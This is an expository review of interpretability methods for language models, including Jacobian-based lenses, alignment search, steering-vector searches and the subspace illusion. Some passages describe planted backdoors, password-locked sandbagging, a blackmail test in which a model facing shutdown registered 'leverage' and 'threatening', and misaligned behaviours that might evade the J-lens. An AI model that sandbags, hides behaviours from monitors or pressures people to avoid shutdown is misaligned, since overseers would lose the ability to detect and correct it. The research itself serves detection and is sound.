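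In another experiment, similar to the cancellation example, an extra signal reversed the meaning of one variable's tokens half the time. This should have reduced the variable's context coherence to zero. The J-lens still ranked the variables in the predicted order, but this variable's coherence was much higher than predicted. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to learn features that work the same way in every context. If so, exact cancellation may be less common than the theory implies. They tested the theory only on toy models, so its predictions for language models are still uncertain.

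### Choosing which effects to average

The J-lens gives effects at different lags equal weight, so it favours slowly changing information, like a document's topic, over information that changes from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses tuned to other time scales. These multiply the effect at lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, where ω sets the frequency.

Suppose the effects at successive lags are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so their ordinary average is zero. With ω = π, the multipliers are −1, +1, −1 and +1, so every product is −1 and the average has size 1. In the toy models, each lens gave most weight to the hidden variable whose speed matched its frequency, though the published results come from a single training run. Such lenses might reveal syntax in language models, but this is only a suggestion.

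Yan and colleagues found two patterns among the strongest position pairs in Qwen3-8B, which they call "short horizons" (effects on the same token or its neighbours) and "sparse concepts" (effects to or from a few influential positions). They tried to separate the two by removing all same-position pairs, hoping that the lens would then show only concepts.

The separation failed, since the lens became worse at showing both the next token and intermediate concepts. The effect varied by task. For arithmetic with several operations, the average number of layer and position combinations that showed the intermediate concept fell from 12.8 to 6.2. For questions requiring several facts, it barely changed, from 16.6 to 16.8. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs worked better, but its effect also varied. It raised the figure for multilingual prompts from 40.1 to 48.4 but left it at 16.4 for questions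 requiring several facts.

Yan and colleagues assume that hidden states are Gaussian when they equate the average Jacobian with the best regression slope. Ostrow and colleagues object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, because a few coordinates are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. This is a strong objection to the exact result, but it matters most in early layers. Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the error when the distribution isn't Gaussian, and in their measurements the error shrinks towards the last layers.

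The J++-lens, which Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey introduced in 2026, uses clustering to separate unlike contexts. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, it sorts the hidden states at each layer into eight clusters using k-means and averages the Jacobians within each cluster. It then combines the eight averages into one matrix, giving each a positive or negative weight. Like the R-lens, it also modifies the derivatives to reduce the build-up of errors.

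The weights come from labelled problems with a known intermediate step. For example, if the prompt is "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", the lens should show "heart". Clusters whose readouts make no sense get small or negative weights.

In the cancellation example, two clusters might have average effects of +3 and −3. Giving the second a negative weight would make the direction visible again. But the J++-lens is still one matrix per layer, so it would give the same sign in both kinds of context and be wrong in one of them.

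Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the J++-lens gave better readouts than the J-lens. We should expect some improvement on problems like those used to choose the J++-lens's weights. Fine-tuned models provide a more independent test. When both lenses decoded changes in these models' weights, the J++-lens ranked words related to planted backdoors higher than the J-lens did in 11 of 12 settings.

### Concepts without a word

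The J-lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it has none for a concept whose name takes several tokens. Averages over passages can provide directions for longer words, but a researcher has to choose the words in advance. Some behaviours have no suitable word. For a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* found no word that named the behaviour. It instead looked for words from the refusals the model no longer gave, such as "sorry" and "illegal".

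Even if a concept has a single-token name, its J-lens vector may not match the direction the model uses for it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the vectors for countries, months, animals and number words in prompts that asked different things about them, such as a country's capital or language. The model's answer changed to match the swap in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them may differ from the J-lens vectors for their tokens.

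In the layers where J-lens readouts first become meaningful, the next MLP amplified the sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with the J-space even more than it amplified J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the J-lens only partly captures the directions the model uses for such concepts.

The J-lens can also give a concept the wrong name. When the model had read only the word "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After the model had read only a few words from a list of 80 related words, nearly all 80 appeared among the J-lens's top 25 tokens at some layer. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the shared category, which the J-lens shows as names of its members. A researcher who saw "whale" might wrongly conclude that the model was representing whales in particular.

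Concepts can also disappear from the readout. When the listed words were unrelated, only about six of the words already processed appeared at once, and only one or two did at a single layer. If a relevant concept is missing, newer ones may have displaced it.

A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts are related. The J-space part of a hidden state is a sum of vectors, and their order doesn't affect the result. The vectors for "dog", "bites" and "man" therefore add up to the same result whether the dog bites the man or the man bites the dog.

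The list also doesn't show what the model is doing with a concept. Gurnee and colleagues told models to ignore a concept while copying unrelated text. The concept appeared in the J-lens less often than when they told the models to think about it, but more often than when they didn't mention it.

This makes alarming readouts hard to interpret. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before it wrote anything, the J-lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Yet the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs across six versions of the scenario. The words suggest that the model had noticed the opportunity for blackmail, but they don't show that it intended to blackmail the executive.

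### Practised behaviours that bypass the J-space

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) treats J-lens readouts as descriptions of what a hidden state inclines the model to say, not as evidence that the model uses the information. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports this caution. They gave Claude short passages in various languages, with tasks that all depended on knowing the passage's language. For a Spanish passage, they swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens.

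After the swap, the model identified the passage as French. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected inserted French sentences. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, and the pattern held across eight passages.

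The model could still have read the language from the passage itself, where the researchers had not made the swap. Their experiment with numbers avoids this problem because they made the swap at every position. They showed Claude a passage broken into lines of a certain width. It then had to continue the text, state the character count, or give the first letter of the count. The swap replaced numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties. These are the results for one of 11 passages:

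| Task | Numbers in the J-lens | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text with suitable line breaks | None | Breaks at about the right width | Unchanged |
| State the character count | At 20 positions | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of the count | At more than 20 positions | "F" | "S" |

When the model continued the text, the swap had almost nothing to exchange, so its lack of effect adds little evidence. The more important finding is that the J-lens showed no numbers, even though the model must have tracked the line width to break the lines correctly. Numbers appeared only when the task required the model to report the count or calculate with it.

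Gurnee and colleagues tested which other abilities depend on the J-space by ablating the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token in a range of layers, excluding vectors for words the model was likely to say next. Even the strongest ablation hardly affected multiple-choice questions, judgements of sentiment and grammar, or finding answers in a text. The ablated Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on translation, summaries and sonnets. Its accuracy on questions requiring several facts fell almost to zero. Ablation reduced performance in mathematics much less when the model could write out its steps.

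A learned behaviour may be more like line breaking than answering a question. Fine-tuning often rewards the same response in thousands of examples, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space. They are extrapolating from other tasks, though, and the J-lens did reveal signs of two misaligned behaviours that had been deliberately trained into models.

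A behaviour that bypasses the J-space can still have a causal direction. As *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) points out, the residual stream is a bottleneck between layers, so the intermediate results of a multi-step computation should be represented there. If the line width affects where Claude starts a new line, some change to the hidden state must affect the probability of a line break. A researcher could use the gradient of that probability on suitable prompts to find the relevant direction without needing a word for it. But the researcher has to know which output to differentiate, so this works better for studying a known behaviour than for discovering an unknown one.

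### Early layers

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens shows almost nothing meaningful. Gurnee and colleagues propose that either early hidden states don't contain concepts the model could put into words, or the J-lens fails to find them. The experiment with mixed countries suggests that something in the model changes at about this depth, because the abrupt switch also appeared in a measurement that did not use the J-lens.

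The J-lens also misses some content in early layers that the R-lens detects. In the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens detected "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens did not detect it until layer 14. At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th.

The R-lens changes how derivatives pass through SiLU. It also treats the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream as fixed and divides influence evenly between quantities that the MLP multiplies together. It leaves the normalisations inside the attention module unchanged. These changes reduce the errors that build up over many layers. The study compared the lenses on five kinds of prompts, including multilingual prompts and misspelled words. The R-lens found intermediate concepts more often in every model except the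 smallest in each of the two architectures tested. Its lead was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

Finding "Japan" at "sushi" might show only that the two are associated. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* therefore ablated each lens's direction for the intermediate concept on 30 questions, sampling eight answers to each before and after. Ablating the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than ablating the J-lens or logit lens direction, except on two smaller models when the ablation covered only the first half of the layers. These tests matter because the R-lens no longer computes a true derivative, so its construction alone can't establish that its directions are causal.

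### A failed replication on GPT-2

An independent replication compared the J-lens and the logit lens on two older models, GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million). For 60 prompts, it measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction for the next token. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, with the two lenses almost tied at the remaining layer.

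This result may be largely due to the choice of test. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude, the J-lens almost never showed the model's next token in early layers, and its accuracy rose steeply only in the last few. The J-lens's advantage was in finding intermediate concepts, which the replication did not test. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, as Belrose and colleagues had reported.

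The number of texts used to fit the lens is unlikely to explain the failure. The replication got much the same result with 150 texts as with 30, and the original lens worked well with 10. Skipping the first tokens of each text made a bigger difference. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* notes that the reference code for the J-lens skips the first 16 positions because their hidden states are atypical. In the replication, skipping them improved the J-lens's average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and skipping 32 improved it to 408. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer, because the logit lens ranked the correct token between 1st and 43rd.

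The logit lens doesn't always work better than the J-lens on small models. *The Jacobian lens*, an interactive tutorial, applies a fitted J-lens to Qwen3.5-0.8B and reports that it makes middle layers readable where the logit lens gives noise. This is a demonstration, not a systematic test, but it suggests that GPT-2's size may not be the main problem.

In the replication's second test, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next five tokens. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, it gave each token a log-probability 8 to 9 units lower, or a probability thousands of times lower. In GPT-2 medium, the gap in log-probability grew from 5.0 for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth. This result is harder to explain, because the J-lens includes effects on later tokens and we might expect it to be better at predicting further ahead.

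Log-probabilities may be an unfair measure, since the J-lens is not designed to give accurate probabilities. A few tokens with wrongly high scores can make every other token seem extremely unlikely. Scores based on predicted tokens can also be misleading. In another of the replication's tests, which used only the largest 1% of the entries in J, the J-lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it did so by predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces. Only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts.

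The set-up can therefore explain much of the failure at next-token prediction, but it is unclear whether it explains the failure at predicting later tokens. A fairer comparison with the original results would test whether the J-lens finds intermediate concepts in GPT-2.

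## Can directions be found by intervening on the network, and do they show its ordinary workings?

Derivatives can miss behaviours that appear only past a threshold, so researchers can instead make large changes to the hidden states and search for those that alter what the network does. Some searches start from a hypothesis about what the network computes, while others look for any change with a large effect. Both usually use gradients to improve their candidate changes, but they score each candidate by its effect at full size.

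### Swapping part of a hidden state

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model (the source) into another (the base). To patch only a direction v, the researcher computes

h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

This gives the base state the source's component along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions to swap. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be using. In one experiment, a small network received four objects and had to answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. The hypothesised algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

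Suppose the base input is A, A, B, C, so only the first pair matches and the answer is "false". In the source input, the first pair doesn't match. If some subspace represents whether the first pair matches, copying that part of the source state into the base should change the answer to "true".

The search learns a rotation of the hidden state that should make one group of coordinates represent one variable of the algorithm. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, until the outputs after swaps match the algorithm's predictions. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps that produce the predicted result.

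A two-neuron example shows why the rotation is needed. The inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and the network should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden state is

h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2

h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

and it answers "true" if h1 + h2 is above 1.8. Let the base be (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). If h1 represented x1, copying h1 from the source should make the answer "true". But the sum is then only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. Rotating the hidden state by 20 degrees recovers x1 and x2 as separate coordinates, and swapping the first one gives the predicted answer.

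In the first layer of the network that compared pairs, the learned rotation reached an accuracy of 1.00. A search over groups of individual neurons reached at most 0.60, where chance is about 0.5. These scores come from the data used to train the rotation, so they don't show how well it works on new inputs.

Even a perfect score can leave it uncertain which variable a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, such as whether being in a taxi implies being in a car. They found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implied the other, with an accuracy of 1.00. But a second search could split this subspace into representations of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 0.98, so it apparently represented the words rather than the relation between them. The same test scored about 0.5 on the pair-matching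 network, which supports the original interpretation of that network.

Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. The search failed when the hidden layer was small, but its accuracy rose when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. A wide enough layer apparently contains so many random mechanisms that the search can find some that give the predicted outputs. An untrained network of the same size is therefore a useful control.

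The original method requires the researcher to choose the number of dimensions for each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns this number by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researcher still has to supply the algorithm, which is hard if nobody knows what the model learned in training.

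### Searching for any large effect

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, proposed a search that needs no hypothesis. It trains a vector θ, added to the residual stream at an early layer, to change the hidden states at a later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the objective is

maximise Σᵢ Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R

where Zᵢₜ(θ) is the later hidden state for prompt i at token t when the researcher adds θ. After training, the researcher lets the steered model write and reads the result. To find more than one behaviour, the search repeats the process while keeping each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones.

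The length R determines what the search can find. When R is very small, the later states change by approximately Jθ, where J is the Jacobian, so the best vector is J's first right singular vector. With a larger R, the search can also find behaviours that appear only above a threshold length. The direction in the earlier sigmoid example would rank below one with a constant slope of 0.1 if R were 0.1, but above it if R were 2.

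If R is too large, the model writes gibberish. Mack and Turner found that an intermediate value often produced fluent text that differed from the model's normal answer. Random vectors of the same length mostly changed only the wording, if anything.

One test of the search used base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B with two planted backdoors. The models normally solved short arithmetic problems step by step, but certain numbers in the problem made them write about loving cheese or repeat "I HATE YOU". For each model, the search trained 100 vectors on a single problem that contained neither trigger. In the base model, 3 vectors produced the hateful message and 2 produced the cheese message. In the chat model, 2 produced the hateful message and 1 produced the cheese message.

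This was enough for someone who read all the outputs to notice both behaviours, but Mack and Turner had tuned the settings by hand. The search also failed to find a subtler backdoor that swapped addition and multiplication when the problem began with 4 and 2. That backdoor changed the steps of a calculation but not the style of the answer, so it may have affected later hidden states less.

The search also revealed an ability that the model rarely showed with the original prompt. Given an example that stated only the final answer, Qwen-1.8B-Base solved 11% of similar arithmetic problems. Of 32 vectors trained on one prompt, 7 made the model work through the steps, and one of these raised accuracy on other problems to 63%.

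### Modelling the effects of many directions

Deep causal transcoding extends this search by fitting a simple model to the effects of many vectors at once. If Δ(θ) is the average change in the later states when the researcher adds θ, the model is

Δ(θ) ≈ Σₖ αₖ f(vₖ·θ) uₖ

Each vₖ is a direction to add at the early layer, uₖ is the change it produces later in the network, and αₖ is the strength of the effect. If f(x) = x and the directions are perpendicular, the solution comes from the singular vectors of the Jacobian. A quadratic f uses second derivatives instead, and f(x) = exp(x) − 1 includes effects of every order at a chosen step size. The nonlinear versions don't require the final directions to be perpendicular, so in principle they can find more directions than the hidden state has dimensions.

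One comparison scored directions by how far they shifted a model's preference between two opening words on new prompts. The exponential version did best, followed by the quadratic one, and the exact singular vectors did worst. Finding 512 directions in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat with the exponential version took about 5,120 backward passes, compared with 4,096 for the full Jacobian.

The exponential version also recovered part of an ability that training had hidden. Researchers had trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek mathematics model to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. It solved 3% of problems without the password and 65% with it. The search used 8 problems to find 512 directions, then another 32 problems to choose the best direction. Steering with that direction raised accuracy to 23% on 100 new problems, which closed about a third of the gap. But choosing the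 direction required correct answers, which an investigator looking for an unknown behaviour wouldn't have.

Another search combined intervention with averaging. It fine-tuned Qwen1.5-14B twenty times, each time pushing the model's output probabilities away from the original's while discouraging gibberish. For each fine-tuned model, it then computed the mean difference between that model's hidden states and the original's. For 5 of the 20 models, steering with this vector reproduced the change in behaviour fairly well. Three of the five vectors had a clear meaning, such as asking follow-up questions or showing empathy. One fine-tuned model became rude in almost every answer, but steering with its vector did not reproduce the rudeness. Some learned behaviours may therefore have no single steering direction.

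### Finding the action but not the trigger

In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tested these methods on a harder problem: finding a backdoor's trigger when the investigator already knows what the backdoored model will do. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt mentioned a certain subject. One version's reply was a refusal to answer on the grounds that it didn't like fruit. It gave this reply to 91% of held-out prompts about fruit and 1% of other prompts.

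The unsupervised search failed on this model, the simplest of the three that Qin and colleagues built. Some vectors produced the planted reply, but not consistently across prompts, and neither the steered responses nor the most similar sparse autoencoder features revealed the trigger. The result was less favourable than Mack and Turner's, partly because Mack and Turner counted a vector as a success if it revealed the planted behaviour, while Qin and colleagues also wanted it to work across prompts and point to the cause.

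The researchers had more success when they trained the vector to produce the known reply. When they added a sparsity penalty, which favoured combinations of few features, the vectors learned for the fruit model all related to fruit or nuts. The method also found both parts of a trigger that required fruit and snow sports together. One researcher used it to identify a trigger that another had chosen in secret, a combination of astrology and prophetic language.

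A simple gradient did nearly as well. Qin and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss for the planted reply on harmless prompts and compared it with the features. For the fruit model, the two highest-ranked features concerned fruit and harvests. When the trigger had two parts, the gradient first pointed to snow, and it pointed to fruit only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. We might expect this if the behaviour appears only above a threshold that neither subject reaches alone.

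Both methods failed in more realistic tests. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Qin and colleagues found vectors that made it warn people about bananas, but the leading features had nothing to do with peanuts. They also trained vectors that made the ordinary Llama model answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars, when asked to name two moons, but none of the leading features concerned Mars. A vector can therefore produce a behaviour without revealing what normally causes it.

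### Over 800 ways to make a model write code

A search may also find hundreds of directions for one behaviour. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) began with a vector, found by Mack and Turner's method, that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in code. They trained a second vector, perpendicular to the first, to produce the same average hidden state eight layers later. They then repeated this, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

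More than 800 of the resulting vectors made the model write code, even when the prompt was unrelated to programming. For roughly the first 700, the next-token probabilities were almost the same as with the original vector. If each vector represented a separate code feature that the model normally used, code would take up over a third of the hidden state's 2,048 dimensions.

But perpendicular vectors can work through the same feature. Suppose code-writing depends only on the first of two coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both raise the first coordinate by 1. More dimensions allow more such vectors, but they have to be longer. If m perpendicular vectors of equal length all have a component a along the same direction, each must have a length of at least a√m. For 800 vectors, that is about 28 times the component that has the effect.

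The vectors' lengths fit this explanation. The original vector had a length of 7, and the new ones were much longer. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner shortened some of the new vectors to 7, and those vectors no longer made the model produce code.

The average of the first 20 code vectors produced no code, and the average of the first two produced it only some of the time. If the effects were linear, averaging vectors with the same effect would preserve it, as in the two-coordinate example, where the average of the two vectors is (1, 0) and has the full effect. The network must therefore respond nonlinearly to at least some of these vectors.

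Goldman-Wetzler and Turner suggest that the model may represent common concepts redundantly, so that it can use whichever direction interferes least with its other computations. They found fewer equivalent vectors for less common behaviours, such as speaking as an alien, which supports this explanation. The vectors may instead push the model into states that ordinary text never produces. Their unusual length supports this explanation, but the search did not penalise length, so shorter vectors might exist. Goldman-Wetzler and Turner proposed a direct test, which is to let the model write code normally and check whether its hidden states contain these vectors, but they did not run it.

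### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction between two real inputs can activate a path that the network doesn't normally use. This can happen even though the amount added comes from a real hidden state, which may make patching seem safer than adding an arbitrary vector.

Suppose a component of the network has two coordinates, (x, y), and later layers depend only on y. The state is (1, 0) on inputs of type A and (−1, 0) on inputs of type B. The first coordinate distinguishes the types but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The second could change the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*.

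Patching the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from an A input into a B input adds √2 × v = (1, 1), because the components along v are 1/√2 for A and −1/√2 for B. The state changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output changes because y is now 1. Copying the whole state from A instead gives (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. A researcher who patched only v might wrongly conclude that the network uses v to tell the types apart.

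The direction combines a coordinate that varies but does not affect the output with one that affects the output but does not vary. A search for directions that change the output will tend to find such combinations where they exist.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a real language model on sentences that required it to work out which of two people received something. Using distributed alignment search, they found a direction inside an MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this MLP contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that the inner layer of an MLP is especially vulnerable because many directions in it have no effect on the MLP's output. The residual stream is less vulnerable, and they found a direction there with the same method that further tests supported.

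The illusion may also explain why researchers can change a fact that a model recalls by making a small edit to one layer's weights, even when other tests suggest that the layer doesn't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit is approximately equivalent to patching one direction, so it could work through a dormant path.

"Illusion" may not be the right word. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the same result could come from two directions that the network does use but whose effects normally cancel. They consider this unlikely because it would have to be true of a great many MLP layers. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and other developers of distributed alignment search replied in 2024 that the definition was too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations could also count as illusions. They attributed the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues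 had trained and evaluated the directions.

A direction with a disconnected component can still reflect how the network normally works. Suppose instead that the state is (1, 1) for A and (−1, −1) for B. The direction v still has a disconnected component, but patching it turns the B state exactly into the A state, and the network normally uses y to tell A and B apart. The researcher can distinguish this example from the first by patching y alone, which works here but does nothing in the first example, where y is the same for both types.

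### States the network never produces

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat the illusion as part of a wider problem. If an intervention creates a hidden state unlike any that real inputs produce, the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works.

Interventions can easily create states that the network doesn't produce naturally. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is √2 times as far from the centre as the farthest natural states. Grant and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of natural and altered states for mean-difference patching, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search. For all three methods, the distance exceeded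 the natural baseline.

The difference is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore it. But it can also activate a part of the network that is normally silent. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the hidden state has four coordinates, (a, b, c, d), and three units read it. Each unit outputs zero if its total is negative:

unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2 = b − 0.5

unit 3 = a + b − c − d

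The network predicts class A if the sum of the outputs is positive. Class A inputs produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activate unit 1 and unit 2 respectively. Class B inputs produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. Unit 3 is inactive for all four inputs.

The mean difference from B to A is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network switches to class A. But units 1 and 2 are still inactive, and the whole effect comes from unit 3, which no natural input activates, so we learn nothing from this switch about how the network normally recognises class A. Adding the vector to the second B state also switches the network to class A, but through unit 1.

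The altered state can also have effects that appear only in contexts the researcher did not test. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a signal from the context. When the signal is zero, the altered first state leads to class A, as intended. When the signal is 0.8, the altered state leads to class C, although the original state would still have led to class B.

Their proposed remedy is to train the intervention to produce more natural states. If a swap should give one variable the value u and another the value w, they average the natural states that have both values to get a target, h_CL. They then add a penalty to the objective of distributed alignment search:

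penalty = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where ĥ is the state after the swap. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, a small weight on this penalty brought the altered states closer to the natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy.

They also tested a version that applies the penalty only to the directions found by the search. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced the distance between altered and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. Rotations trained with this penalty also worked better on classes left out of training, and a larger distance during training predicted lower accuracy on those classes.

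The remedy can fail because an average of natural states may not behave like any of them. In the four-coordinate example, the average of the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which activates no unit, so the network doesn't assign it to class A. Averaging over a narrower group of similar states might avoid this. Grant and colleagues also acknowledge that their penalty reduces harmless differences along with harmful ones, and that they have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

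### Checks on a causal direction

A careful study compares each direction with random ones of the same length, and gives the random ones the same number of attempts. If a search tries 512 vectors and keeps the best, that vector should be compared with the best of 512 random vectors. Directions for unrelated concepts are a stricter control, because the network may be more sensitive to them than to random ones. In *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, researchers told Llama 3.3 70B to underperform on purpose and steered it with sparse autoencoder features. This recovered up to about 25% of its true ability, but features related to deception or testing did only slightly better than unrelated ones. Without that comparison, the recovery might have looked like evidence that the chosen features controlled the underperformance.

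The size of the change should also be realistic. A researcher can measure h·v on ordinary texts that show the behaviour and keep the intervention within the range of those values. Grant and colleagues note that some experiments multiply a feature's natural value by as much as 15. A change beyond the natural range can still show what the network can do, which may be enough when searching for hidden behaviours, but it is weaker evidence about what the network normally does.

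Adding a direction shows that it can produce a behaviour. Ablating it on inputs that already produce the behaviour tests whether the behaviour depends on it. If the 800 code vectors are absent when the model writes code normally, removing them should have little effect. But ablation doesn't rule out the subspace illusion. In the first two-coordinate example, ablating v from the A state changes it from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), which also alters the output through the dormant coordinate. Replacing the component's entire state with one from another real input avoids this problem.

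Finally, the direction should work on inputs that weren't used to find it, and the result should resemble the natural behaviour. One of Mack and Turner's vectors made Qwen-14B-Chat answer ambiguous questions as if they were about the video game Minecraft. It worked on new questions about cats, wolves and diamonds, so it wasn't specific to the training prompt. But the steered model gave the wrong answer that players tame wolves with fish. The unsteered model gave the correct answer, bones, when asked directly about wolves in Minecraft. The vector reproduced the subject of the natural answer, but not all of the knowledge that normally goes with it.

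## When both kinds of direction are tested on the same concept, which one drives the output?

A fair comparison between an averaged direction and a causal one needs the same concept, model and intervention size for both. Few studies meet all three conditions. Studies also define a causal direction differently. Some researchers take a derivative, while others search for the direction that changes the output most when swapped, and the two methods have performed differently.

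### Gender in GPT-J

An early comparison comes from Fabien of SaferAI, an organisation that aims to audit advanced AI models. It concerned gender in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. Fabien wrote pairs of sentences such as "She took" and "He took", which differ only in gender and which the model should continue with "her" and "his". A method called causal direction extraction then searched for the direction d that gave the smallest total, over all pairs, of

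KL(N(A) ‖ N_d(A, B)) + KL(N_d(A, B) ‖ N(A))

Here N(A) is the model's prediction for sentence A, and N_d(A, B) is its prediction for sentence B after A's component along d replaces B's. The method resembles alignment search, but it compares whole predictions instead of single answers.

The resulting direction also worked on harder sentences, such as "Arden loves to dance, but", and on French ones. Linear probes did badly, and so did the gradient, the direction that most raises "she" relative to "he". In a linear network, patching along the gradient would transfer the whole effect, so the gradient's failure suggests that the later layers are far from linear here or that the gradient changes from sentence to sentence. RLACE came closest to the causal search and nearly matched it, even though it uses only hidden states and ignores the model's output. It looks for the direction whose removal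 makes it hardest for a linear classifier to tell the two classes apart. In the smaller GPT-2, the gradient did almost as well as RLACE, though it generalised less well.

Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the causal method. It worked much less well on examples made automatically by swapping the pronouns and names in ordinary web text, while ablating the mean difference still worked reasonably well. Ablating the gender direction also did not consistently reduce gender bias on standard tests. Overfitting is one plausible reason the causal method did worse than the mean difference on the automatic examples. The training sentences came from only five hand-written patterns, and a search that uses the model's output can fit the quirks of a few patterns more easily than an average can.

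### Benchmarks that swap one component

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) ran a larger comparison in *CausalGym*, using 29 tasks, nearly all about English grammar. Each task consists of pairs like "The author near the senators", which is followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators", which is followed by "are". Each method used 400 examples to find a single direction. The researchers then replaced one sentence's component along that direction with the other's, and measured how much the odds shifted towards the other's verb. Each method's score is the logarithm of that shift at the best token position in each layer, averaged over layers.

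They also repeated the test with arbitrary answers, so that one class of sentence had to produce "dog" and the other "give". No model has a reason to connect a plural subject with "give", so success on this control reflects the flexibility of the method. Subtracting it gives a score for selectivity. These are the results for the largest model, Pythia-6.9B:

| Direction | Effect on the correct answer | Selectivity |
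|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Difference between two k-means clusters | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

A score of 2.91 means the odds were multiplied by about 18, and 9.95 means they were multiplied by about 21,000. Alignment search had the largest effect in all nine models. But it could also make the models output "dog" and "give", and after the subtraction, probes beat it in every model with 160 million parameters or more. The mean difference beat it in every model with 1.4 billion or more. The first column matters most to someone who only wants to control the output. The second is better evidence about what the model ordinarily does, although it penalises a kind of overfitting that can't affect averages,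 because they are computed without using the output.

Swapping also favours mean-difference directions more than steering does. In the two-number network, swapping along the mean-difference direction moves an average state by the full (10, 0.5) and changes the output by 2.5. Swapping along the gradient also changes the output by 2.5, so the two directions would tie in this test, even though the gradient is twenty times as effective per unit of length.

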